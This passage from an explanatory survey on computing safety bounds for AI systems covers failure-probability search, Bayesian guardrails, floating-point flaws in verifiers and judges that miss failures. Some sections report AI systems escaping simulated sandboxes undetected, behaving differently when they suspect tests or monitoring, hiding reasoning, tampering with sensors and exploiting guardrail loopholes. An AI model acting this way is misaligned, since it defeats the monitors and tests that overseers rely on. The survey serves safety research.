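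The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using prompts designed to provoke failures. The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the failure probability was small when answers were very short. In one task, the model had to complete an email address in at most 16 tokens, and it failed if it revealed a real address from a leaked collection. For Qwen3-4B, an average of 16 runs per prompt bounded the average probability of a leak between 48.3% and 48.7%.

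The gaps were already much wider for answers of up to 32 tokens. The table shows how extra runs narrowed the average gap for Qwen3-4B on two tasks, insecure code and toxic text.

| Search covers all partial answers more likely than | Code: runs per prompt | Code: gap (points) | Toxic text: runs per prompt | Toxic text: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 219 | 39 | 82 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,161 | 25 | 561 | 22 |
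| 1 in 10,000 | 6,126 | 15 | 4,068 | 18 |

On toxic text, about 50 times as many runs narrowed the gap by only a third. The gap also cannot shrink below the total probability of the ignored tokens, which stays undecided however long the search runs. That probability averaged about 2 percentage points on these two tasks in the main experiments, so the search cannot reach an upper bound of one in a million unless it keeps many more tokens.

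Wadhwa and colleagues mostly ask the easier question of whether a prompt's risk is above or below 10%. On toxic text, their search proved a risk above 10% for 7.6 times as many prompts as a method that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This is weak evidence that the search beats ordinary statistical testing. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough to sample about 78 answers of 32 tokens, and if 30% of them were toxic, a 95% lower confidence bound would be well above 10%.

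They also tried their own implementation of the method of Nazeri and colleagues on 50 prompts per task. Even with 1.1 to 1.8 times as many model runs, it proved a risk above 10% for fewer prompts on both tasks and with both models. This doesn't show which search is better at finding very rare harm, where guiding the search towards harmful answers should matter more.

A narrower sampler is easier to verify. On the code task, the average gap for Qwen3-4B fell from 25 points to 1 when the sampler used a lower temperature and chose among at most 20 tokens. The gap fell to zero when the model always chose the most likely token, because only one answer was possible. A developer who controls these settings can verify the sampler that users will get. If the model's weights are public, anyone can change the settings, and the bound no longer applies.

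When a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, the tree is too large for this method, so Wadhwa and colleagues sample 50 chains for each prompt and search only the answers that could follow each chain. The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but any claim about the other chains is statistical.

They combine search and sampling across prompts in a similar way. From 300 random prompts in the toxic-text task, they conclude with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has a risk above 10% on at least 14% of such prompts. The search proved a risk of at most 10% for 142 of the 300. Counting the other 158, including those the search left undecided, as exceeding 10% gives an upper bound of about 58% on the share of prompts above that threshold. More searching could narrow this 14–58% range by settling the undecided prompts, and more random prompts would reduce the sampling error.

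## Can a world model bound the harm of an action more tightly with more computation?

More data can tighten a world model's bound on the harm of an action, but more computation mainly makes the calculation of that bound more accurate. An unfinished calculation may give a number that is too low.

Earlier methods bound how often a system produces an output that a judge would count as a failure. But whether an action causes harm also depends on how the world responds, and nobody knows exactly how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the harm using many theories of the world at once.

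### A guardrail that uses several theories

Several theories may fit the evidence equally well, with one of them right but nobody knowing which. The highest risk that any of them predicts for an action can't be lower than the risk predicted by the right theory. A *guardrail* can therefore use this highest prediction as an upper bound and reject any action whose bound exceeds a limit. This is safer than a majority vote among the theories on whether the action is dangerous, which could go against the right one.

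Some theories fit the evidence better than others. Bayesian inference gives each theory a *prior weight* before any data arrive, then multiplies this weight by the probability of the data under the theory and rescales the products to add up to 1. Each rescaled product is a theory's *posterior weight*, the probability that the theory is true given the data. The guardrail excludes theories with very little posterior weight, so the cut-off has to be low enough that the true theory rarely falls below it.

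Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "guaranteed safe" AI system as having a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Here, the weighted theories serve as the world model, the definition of harm as the specification, and the guardrail as the verifier.

### An example with three theories

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and proposes raising the pressure in a pipe. It has three theories about the pipe's valve, each with a prior weight of one third.

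| Theory | Chance of a drip in a routine test | Chance of a dangerous leak at the higher pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 10% | 0.1% |
| The valve is worn | 20% | 1% |
| The valve is cracked | 50% | 30% |

Each test without a drip multiplies the three weights by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 before rescaling. The next table shows the weights after a series of such tests, and its last column gives the highest risk predicted by any theory whose weight is above a cut-off of just under 1/60 (about 1.7%).

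| Tests without a drip | Sound | Worn | Cracked | Average risk over all theories | Highest risk above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 30% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.5% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 30% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 23.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 35 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the limit is 5%, a guardrail that uses the average would allow the higher pressure after five tests. If the valve is cracked, that average is more than 20 times too low. The cautious guardrail does not allow the higher pressure until the seventh test, when the weight of the "cracked" theory falls below the cut-off.

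### Why the true theory rarely loses nearly all its weight

The cut-off of 1/60 comes from a short argument about the true theory's weight, w. Suppose the next observation is z. Let p(z) be its probability under the true theory, and let m(z) be the weighted average of its probabilities under all the theories. By Bayes' rule,

new weight = w × p(z)/m(z)

It is easier to follow 1/w, which grows as the true theory loses weight. The observation z multiplies 1/w by m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the average multiplier is

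Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

where the sum covers every observation that is possible under the true theory. On average, then, 1/w does not grow.

For example, suppose the valve is worn, so that 1/w starts at 3. The test has a 20% chance of showing a drip, which raises 1/w to 4, and an 80% chance of showing no drip, which lowers it to 2.75. The average value of 1/w after the test is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.75 = 3, the same as before.

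So 1/w behaves like a gambler's fortune when the bets are fair or worse. By Ville's inequality, 1/w has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior value. In the example, the prior weight is one third, and a twentieth of that is 1/60.

### The bounds for dependent and independent data

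The general result uses the following symbols:

- i stands for any theory on a list, which may be infinite, and i* is the true one.
- P(i*) is the prior weight of the true theory, which must be above zero.
- D is the data so far, and x is the current situation together with the proposed action.
- h(i, x, D) is the probability of harm under theory i.
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
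- α is the cut-off, which must be below δ × P(i*).
- S is the set of theories that the guardrail takes seriously. A theory belongs to S if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(i*, x, D) ≤ the largest h(i, x, D) among the theories i in S

at every stage of data collection and for every x. The observations may depend on one another and on the system's earlier actions. As with a confidence sequence, the system can therefore keep its tightest result and permanently discard any theory that has dropped out of S. If no theories are left, either the unlikely 5% has happened or the true theory was never on the list.

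A simpler version of the bound doesn't require computing S. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, takes the largest product and divides it by δ × P(i*). The result is much looser. After five tests of the valve it is 59%, compared with 30% for the bound that uses S, and before any tests it is 600%, which is vacuous.

The other main result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories make identical predictions. With enough data, the true theory is then certain to end up with the largest weight. The guardrail picks the theory c with the largest product of weight and harm. If w(c) and h(c) are its weight and its probability of harm, then

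w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(i*) × h(i*)

Since w(i*) is at least w(c), h(c) is at least h(i*), so the cautious theory's prediction is a valid upper bound. This rule doesn't require knowing the true theory's prior weight. However, the bound can be false until there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. If the valve is cracked but happens not to drip in its first eight tests, the rule picks the "worn" theory and gives a bound of 1%.

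### A test on an exploding slot machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried these guardrails in a simulated game with ten arms to pull. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features add to the payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough to calculate every weight exactly. Random noise also affects the payout, and the machine explodes if the payout is too high, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

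Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10% per action, though it allowed almost none when the limit was low enough. This is expected, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The guardrail for dependent data was very sensitive to α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, though in some settings the agent died more often and earned less reward than with that guardrail.

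Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so only the most cautious settings, with α below about 0.00005, carry a 95% guarantee. Larger values gave valid bounds far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low.

### What data improves and what compute improves

Data determine which theories remain plausible. After five tests of the valve, the correct bound is 30% no matter how much computing power the plant has, and only more tests can lower it.

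More compute also improves the estimates of the theories' weights and the search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. Both tasks are trivial with three theories, but in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio wants the theories to be computer programs of any length, which makes exact calculation infeasible. He proposes training a neural network to estimate the weights and to suggest theories that predict harm. A larger network trained for longer can approximate the correct weights better without new data, which Bengio considers good news.

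A search that converges to the correct bound can still underestimate the risk if it stops early. Suppose it has examined the "sound" and "worn" theories but not yet the "cracked" one. The highest risk found so far is 1%, so the guardrail allows the higher pressure. Examining the "cracked" theory would raise that figure to 30%. The search approaches the correct bound from below, but an anytime bound must approach it from above to be safe whenever the computation stops.

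One could make the search sound by assuming that every unexamined theory predicts harm with certainty. The bound would then start at 100% and fall as the search cleared theories. The search could also drop a theory once the examined theories outweighed it by enough, because finding further theories can only reduce its share. But with infinitely many programs, the search would have to clear groups of them at once, as neural network verifiers do with boxes of inputs. Bengio mentions a branch-and-bound certificate of this kind as a better option than sampling, and credits the approach to David Dalrymple.

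If the network overlooks a plausible theory, the guardrail may approve a harmful action. Giving too much weight to a false theory is less dangerous, because it usually just makes the guardrail more cautious (unless the false theory takes so much weight that the true one falls below the cut-off). Overlooked theories are hard to detect by sampling from the network, because it almost never produces them. Bengio suggests also sampling from a more exploratory model and making sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The network could then miss only theories that humans had missed too.

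Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. Methods that would cover everything if they ran forever are at level 6. Level 8 also requires knowing how much remains uncovered after a finite time, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. A learned guardrail that converges does not reach level 8 unless someone can also bound its current error.

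### What if the true theory is missing?

All these bounds assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, "70% heads" and "30% heads". Its confidence will swing between them forever, coming close to 100% for each infinitely often. If only one of them predicts harm from some action, the guardrail will keep switching between allowing and blocking that action.

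With independent data, the weight generally settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict everyday observations well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects more broadly that confirming the true theory is on the list would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm might occur. It argues that this is the original safety problem in another form. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against AI-written posts.

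One reply is to broaden the list to all computer programs. It then includes every theory that a computer can simulate, so nobody has to pick out the true one in advance. But each theory gets a tiny prior weight. If every extra bit in a program's description halves its weight, as Bengio suggests, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a weight of roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. The cut-off has to be even lower, which lets in an enormous number of false theories. It also has to be chosen without knowing how long the true theory is.

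Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model, but this requires a justified bound on how likely they are. If the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe under the model for 100 steps is safe with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

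### Who decides what counts as harm?

The theorems treat harm as a yes-or-no event, and every theory assigns it a probability. Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language and let the meaning of the description vary between theories. The guardrail would then reject an action that is harmful under at least one plausible interpretation.

This doesn't settle what to do if the records of harm are unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, while another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well. If an agent disables a sensor, the new data favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that, with a low enough cut-off, both theories will very probably remain under consideration until the first such failure. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering, provided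 the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### Useful actions and loopholes

A cautious guardrail may block useful actions indefinitely. For example, under one theory, higher pressure is harmless in every test but will burst the pipe next January. Until then, this theory fits the data exactly as well as the true one, so tests can't reduce its relative weight. Extra compute doesn't help either, because the exact calculation also includes this theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example if the plant needs the higher pressure to cool a reactor.

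An agent might also find loopholes in the guardrail. The exact bound resists this because it holds for all actions at once, but a neural network's approximation of it doesn't. If the approximation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving each version of a harmful plan, an agent that tries 30,000 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list such loopholes as another open problem.

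### LawZero's 2026 safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing this programme under the name "Scientist AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses a different danger: training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Such a predictor could deliberately underestimate harm so that the guardrail lets dangerous answers through. To avoid encouraging this, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

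Their guardrail blocks an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The predictor is meant to estimate the average of the theories' predictions, not the most cautious one, so the guardrail doesn't provide the upper bound from the 2024 paper. The safety theorem also measures harm by the exact Bayesian average, which can be far too low when the data give little sign of a hazard, as it was for the cracked valve.

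The theorem concerns the training process. It groups possible predictors into bands according to how far their predictions are from the exact Bayesian ones, and shows that at every step of training

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound holds no matter when training stops, but further training does not tighten it.

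Bengio and colleagues acknowledge neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail makes 100 mistakes for each of them. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a general tendency to underestimate harm could cause all the mistakes at once. They expect such broad errors to put a predictor in a different band. But R is the largest share in any band, so for R to be tiny, dangerous predictors have to be rare in that band too.

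Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the assumption about C, but it holds only in the limit. As the predictor approaches the exact Bayesian answers, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses them. They warn that the error need not shrink steadily. Even a system that uses the exact answers might not be safe enough, because many small risks that each pass the guardrail can add up to a large one.

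LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

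## What can make a sound bound false in practice?

A sound bound can still be false if one of its assumptions fails. The deployed computer may round numbers that the proof treats as exact. The verifier may have a bug, the judge may miss failures, the tests may differ from real use, or the developer may update the system.

More compute doesn't fix any of these problems by itself, and it can turn a true bound into a false one. Suppose a system fails on 10 in 10,000 runs, but the judge detects only half of the failures. After 1,000 runs with no detected failures, the tester's upper bound is 30 in 10,000, which is loose but true. After a million runs with about 500 detected failures, the bound drops to 5.4 in 10,000, which is below the true failure rate.

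### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with unlimited precision, but a real computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The common 32-bit floating-point format can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). Just above that, it can store only every second one, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴.

So the order of addition matters. Suppose a unit adds 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, and the system is safe if the total is at least 1. The exact total is 2.

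- If the computer starts with the ones, it gets 2, then 2²⁴ + 2, which it can store exactly, and finally 2.
- If it starts with 2²⁴, adding 1 twice changes nothing, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0.

A verifier that uses the first order proves the system safe, but a computer that uses the second order gets an unsafe result. Many verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but that doesn't help here because the first order involves no rounding. Calculating with unlimited precision also gives 2, so it doesn't help either.

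The order in which a real system adds numbers can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs are processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums whose results depend on that order as hidden switches in networks that read handwritten digits. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a GPU processed ten images at a time. When the same GPU processed one image at a time, the switch flipped and accuracy fell to 0.11%.

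They then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight missed a switch that responded to the precision of the arithmetic, and all eight missed one based on a longer version of the sum above, with 512 ones. (The second switch didn't flip in any of the environments they tried, but the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow an order that would flip it.)

A verifier can avoid this problem if the deployed system always uses the same order of operations and the verifier uses that order too, with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

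Rounding seems to matter much less for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that limits how fast the safety margin can change as the input changes. If the margin is 5 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input closer than 2.5 units gets the same label. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images found none at distances users would normally certify, such as 0.3. Lower precision makes the problem worse. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at distances up to about 0.009.

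Murray then added a million to every unit in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. A similar change to a classifier of small colour photos produced counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

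The same paper solves this by calculating how large the rounding error could be anywhere in the region and certifying an input only if its margin also covers that error. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It still takes only milliseconds per image, and on most of the models it rejected few valid certificates.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs taken from neural network code. One program computes x/(1 + |x|), which should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 just above 15. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so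 about one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

Random testing avoids the rounding problem if the testers run exactly the software and hardware that users will get. If the developer later compresses the model to 8-bit numbers to save money, the test results will be for a different system from the one in use.

### Bugs in the verifier

At VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN (the winner), 94 for NeuralSAT, 955 for Agate (an unfinished prototype), and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. The published totals don't separate those mistakes from false proofs of safety.

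The counts can also be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and mark a proof as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs were later found to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for this kind of error. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere nearby. They then discarded any of these planted counterexamples that strong attacks could find, which left 206. Each one makes a property false, so any verifier that reports that property as proven must have a bug.

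α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten of the false properties for two networks that use average pooling, a step that averages neighbouring values. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties for three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the same library to calculate bounds. It assumed that the pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. A longer time limit doesn't help either, since it gives a faulty verifier more chances to finish a false proof.

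Users wouldn't have to trust the verifier if it wrote out a proof that a separate program could check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the final parts of the input region and the slopes and multipliers that gave each part its bound. The checker would confirm that the parts cover the whole region and recompute each bound once. It wouldn't have to choose splits or tune slopes, so it could be much simpler than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing tool works with a specific verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require a proof for every claim of safety.

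Researchers can also prove that the verifier's own code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for the certifier that Murray later tested. They first found bugs in an earlier, unverified program. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. A bug then made the program calculate far too low a limit on how fast the margin could change. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it certified.

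A deeper problem with the earlier program was its method for measuring how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a figure that is too low. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above, so the result is valid whenever the calculation stops, and more iterations make it tighter. After 11 iterations, their certifier approved 95.74% of the test images at a distance of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified program. Attacks showed that no sound method could have approved more than about 97.5%.

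A proof about code shows only that the code meets its specification. The specification that Tobler and colleagues used describes a network that computes with exact numbers, so Murray could find false certificates without finding any error in their proof. A proof checker has confirmed the theory behind Murray's own method, but the program that implements the method is unverified.

### A judge that misses failures

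Testing directly bounds only the rate of failures that the judge detects. If 10,000 random runs produce no detected failures, that rate is at most 3.0 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the judge catches at least 90% of failures, the detected rate is at least 0.9 times the real rate, so the real rate is at most 3.0/0.9, or 3.3 in 10,000.

The catch rate is usually uncertain too. The tester can estimate it by showing the judge a collection of known failures. If the tester splits the 5% chance of error equally between the catch rate and the rate of detected failures, the bound on detected failures rises from 3.0 to 3.7 in 10,000. The tester then divides that bound by the lowest plausible catch rate.

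| Evidence about the judge | Catch rate is at least | Upper bound on real failures, per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to catch every failure | 100% | 3.0 |
| Certain to catch at least 90% | 90% | 3.3 |
| Caught 35 of 35 known failures | 90% | 4.1 |
| Caught 45 of 50 | 78% | 4.7 |
| Caught 9 of 10 | 56% | 6.6 |

A judge that caught 90% of the known failures may well have a true catch rate below 90%, as the last two rows show. Running the system more often lowers the bound on detected failures, but only testing the judge on more known failures can reduce the uncertainty about its catch rate. Without any evidence about that rate, the bound on real failures is vacuous however many runs the tester makes.

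These calculations assume that the known failures are a random sample of all failures. In practice, the known failures are only the ones somebody noticed, so they tend to leave out the kinds that are hard to notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem when it used an automatic monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor might still have missed some cheating, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

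The catch rate can also fall when the model improves. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. AISI tested a version without safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. A catch rate measured on an older model could therefore be much too high for a newer one. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

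False alarms, unlike missed failures, make an upper bound looser but not false, though they can make a lower bound false. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, the upper bound will settle at about that rate or higher, even if the system never fails. Rechecking the flagged outputs can fix this with fairly little work, since there would be only about ten in 10,000 runs. Missed failures are much harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 9,990.

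### Tests that differ from real use

A bound from testing applies to deployment only if the transport assumption holds, and repeating the same kind of test provides no evidence that it does. Sometimes a tester can use a weaker assumption, such as that at most 2% of real prompts are of kinds the tests left out and the rest resemble the test prompts. If the tester assumes that every prompt in the 2% fails, the bound rises from 3.3 in 10,000 to about 2.03%. Ten times as many clean tests would lower it only to 2.00%, so the tester has to cover more kinds of prompts to do better. For agents, the assumption must also cover how each step depends on earlier ones, as with the milestone tests.

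A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use because it can tell that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this won't necessarily behave differently, but 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are monitored. A cautious bound therefore has to allow for that possibility.

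A model might behave well only because it suspects a test, and allowing for this can make the bound much looser. Suppose it suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 clean runs but wouldn't suspect one in real use. Only the other 400 runs are then informative, and they give an upper bound on the failure rate of 75 in 10,000, instead of 3.0. If the model suspects a test in every run, the tests give no bound on its behaviour in real use, however many are run.

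This calculation also requires the tester to know which runs raised the model's suspicion. Testers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no steps when solving mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The absence of written suspicion in a run is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

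A proof that covers every possible input holds whether or not the model recognises tests, because it also covers the inputs the model gets in real use. But the hidden switches that Szász and colleagues built show that the proof has to describe the deployed system.

### Updates to the system

A bound proved for one version of a system may be false for the next, so the running best has to start again whenever a developer changes the weights.

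*Incremental verification* reuses the work behind the old proof instead of its result. In the earlier example, the network's margin is ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), and interval arithmetic on eight boxes proved that it was at least 0.875. Suppose an update changes the 1 to 0.8. The true margin is now 0.8, so the old bound is false. The verifier can keep the eight boxes and recompute the bound on each one, which gives 0.675. This proves a margin of at least 0.6 with eight calculations instead of the 15 in a fresh search. The new bound is sound because the boxes still cover the whole region and the verifier computes every number from the new network. If the update changes the network a lot, the bounds on the old boxes may be too loose, and the verifier then has to split the boxes further.

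Test results are harder to reuse, because the old version's clean runs are no evidence about the new one unless something links the two. The tester also has to divide the permitted chance of error among all the versions. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an unlimited number of versions by making each share proportional to 1/r², where r is the round number. For a total of 5%, the first round gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the eighth about 0.05%. If a tester divided the error this way among upper bounds on failure rates, 10,000 clean runs would give a bound of 3.5 in 10,000 for the first version and 7.6 in 10,000 for the eighth. Most of the work would be repeating the 10,000 runs for each version.

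Wang and colleagues study programs that improve themselves. In each round, a program proposes several edited versions of itself, and their method, BranchCert, determines whether any is good enough to replace the current version. It compares scores on a fixed set of tasks, taken in random order, and stops as soon as a confidence sequence is conclusive. It also predicts new scores from those in earlier rounds, and bets only on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. As in Hsu and Shekhar's method, bad predictions slow the test but don't invalidate it. Even predictions with the wrong sign increased the number of scores needed by only 5.8%.

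Wang and colleagues tested BranchCert on a language model that rewrote its own instructions over eight rounds, in six separate series. BranchCert needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions in 384 replays. A common shortcut, which compares versions on three tasks of each kind, accepted an inadequate version in 57.8% of the replays. BranchCert has to read the tasks in random order, because 20.8% of the decisions were wrong when the tasks of a public benchmark were read in a fixed order.

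The guarantee covers only the scores on the fixed tasks, and it compares each version only with the one before. In these experiments, a new version had to gain at least two percentage points in mathematics and could lose up to two in general knowledge. Five accepted updates could therefore lower the general knowledge score by ten points even if every decision was correct, although scores on new general knowledge questions hardly changed in practice. A developer can prevent this gradual decline by also comparing every version with a fixed standard.

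Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show how to reuse old scores when checking a single update. If a developer picked the current model because it scored highest of several on a set of questions, luck probably inflated its score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The inflated score makes an update look worse by comparison, which tends to make the developer less likely to accept a bad one. Chen and Li prove that the developer can reuse the score and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting an update that is no improvement. With a budget of 256 model runs, reuse gives 256 comparisons instead of 128. The proof requires the developer to decide how to train the update before seeing the scores.

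Chen and Li warn that this doesn't limit the errors that build up over many updates. They also point out that matching a reference answer exactly and winning a judge's approval are different measures of success. A developer who replaces the judge between versions therefore needs a new bound, even if the model stays the same.

Both papers deal with ordinary accuracy, and a check that works well for accuracy can easily miss a rare danger. If an update raised the rate of a dangerous failure from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,500 tasks would still have an 86% chance of showing no such failure.

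## How should a compute budget for assurance be divided?

A developer who has to recheck every new version of a system won't have enough compute to run every possible check. The basic rule is to spend the next hour of computing where it will most tighten the bound that a decision depends on. This works well for random tests, because each extra run helps slightly less than the one before, but badly for proofs, which can show no progress for hours and then suddenly finish. Sometimes it is better to change the system to make it easier to check.

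### Performance profiles

A *performance profile* is a curve that shows how good a method's answer is after a given amount of compute. For a safety bound, it shows how tight the bound is. Different methods have very different profiles.

| Method | Computing needed to halve the bound or gap |
|---|---|
| Random tests without a failure | Twice as many runs |
| Branch and bound on a failure probability, five inputs | About 16 times as many boxes |
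| Interval iteration, for a machine with a 0.1% chance of stopping at each step | About 693 more rounds, however small the gap already is |
| Branch and bound on whether a property holds | Unpredictable |

A verifier's lower bound on a safety margin might stay at −0.01 for an hour and then rise above zero in the next minute. The developer can't claim that the property holds until the bound is above zero.

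A tighter bound is useful only if it could change a decision. If a regulator requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, lowering the upper bound from 2 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 isn't enough to pass. If the lower bound is already above the limit, lowering the upper bound can't help.

When returns diminish steadily, a tester can plan one run at a time. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on dividing samples among groups, shows that giving each new sample to the group where it helps most produces the best possible division at every total budget. This assumes the tester knows how much results vary within each group. The same approach can fail for proofs, because the next hour's success may depend on an hour of work that showed no visible progress.

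A verifier also has to divide its compute between calculating a tighter bound on each part of the problem and splitting the parts further. Both bring diminishing returns. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) presents a method that keeps a running average of how much recent splits have raised the bound, and uses it to determine when to switch to a slower, tighter calculation.

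### Dividing tests between two kinds of failure

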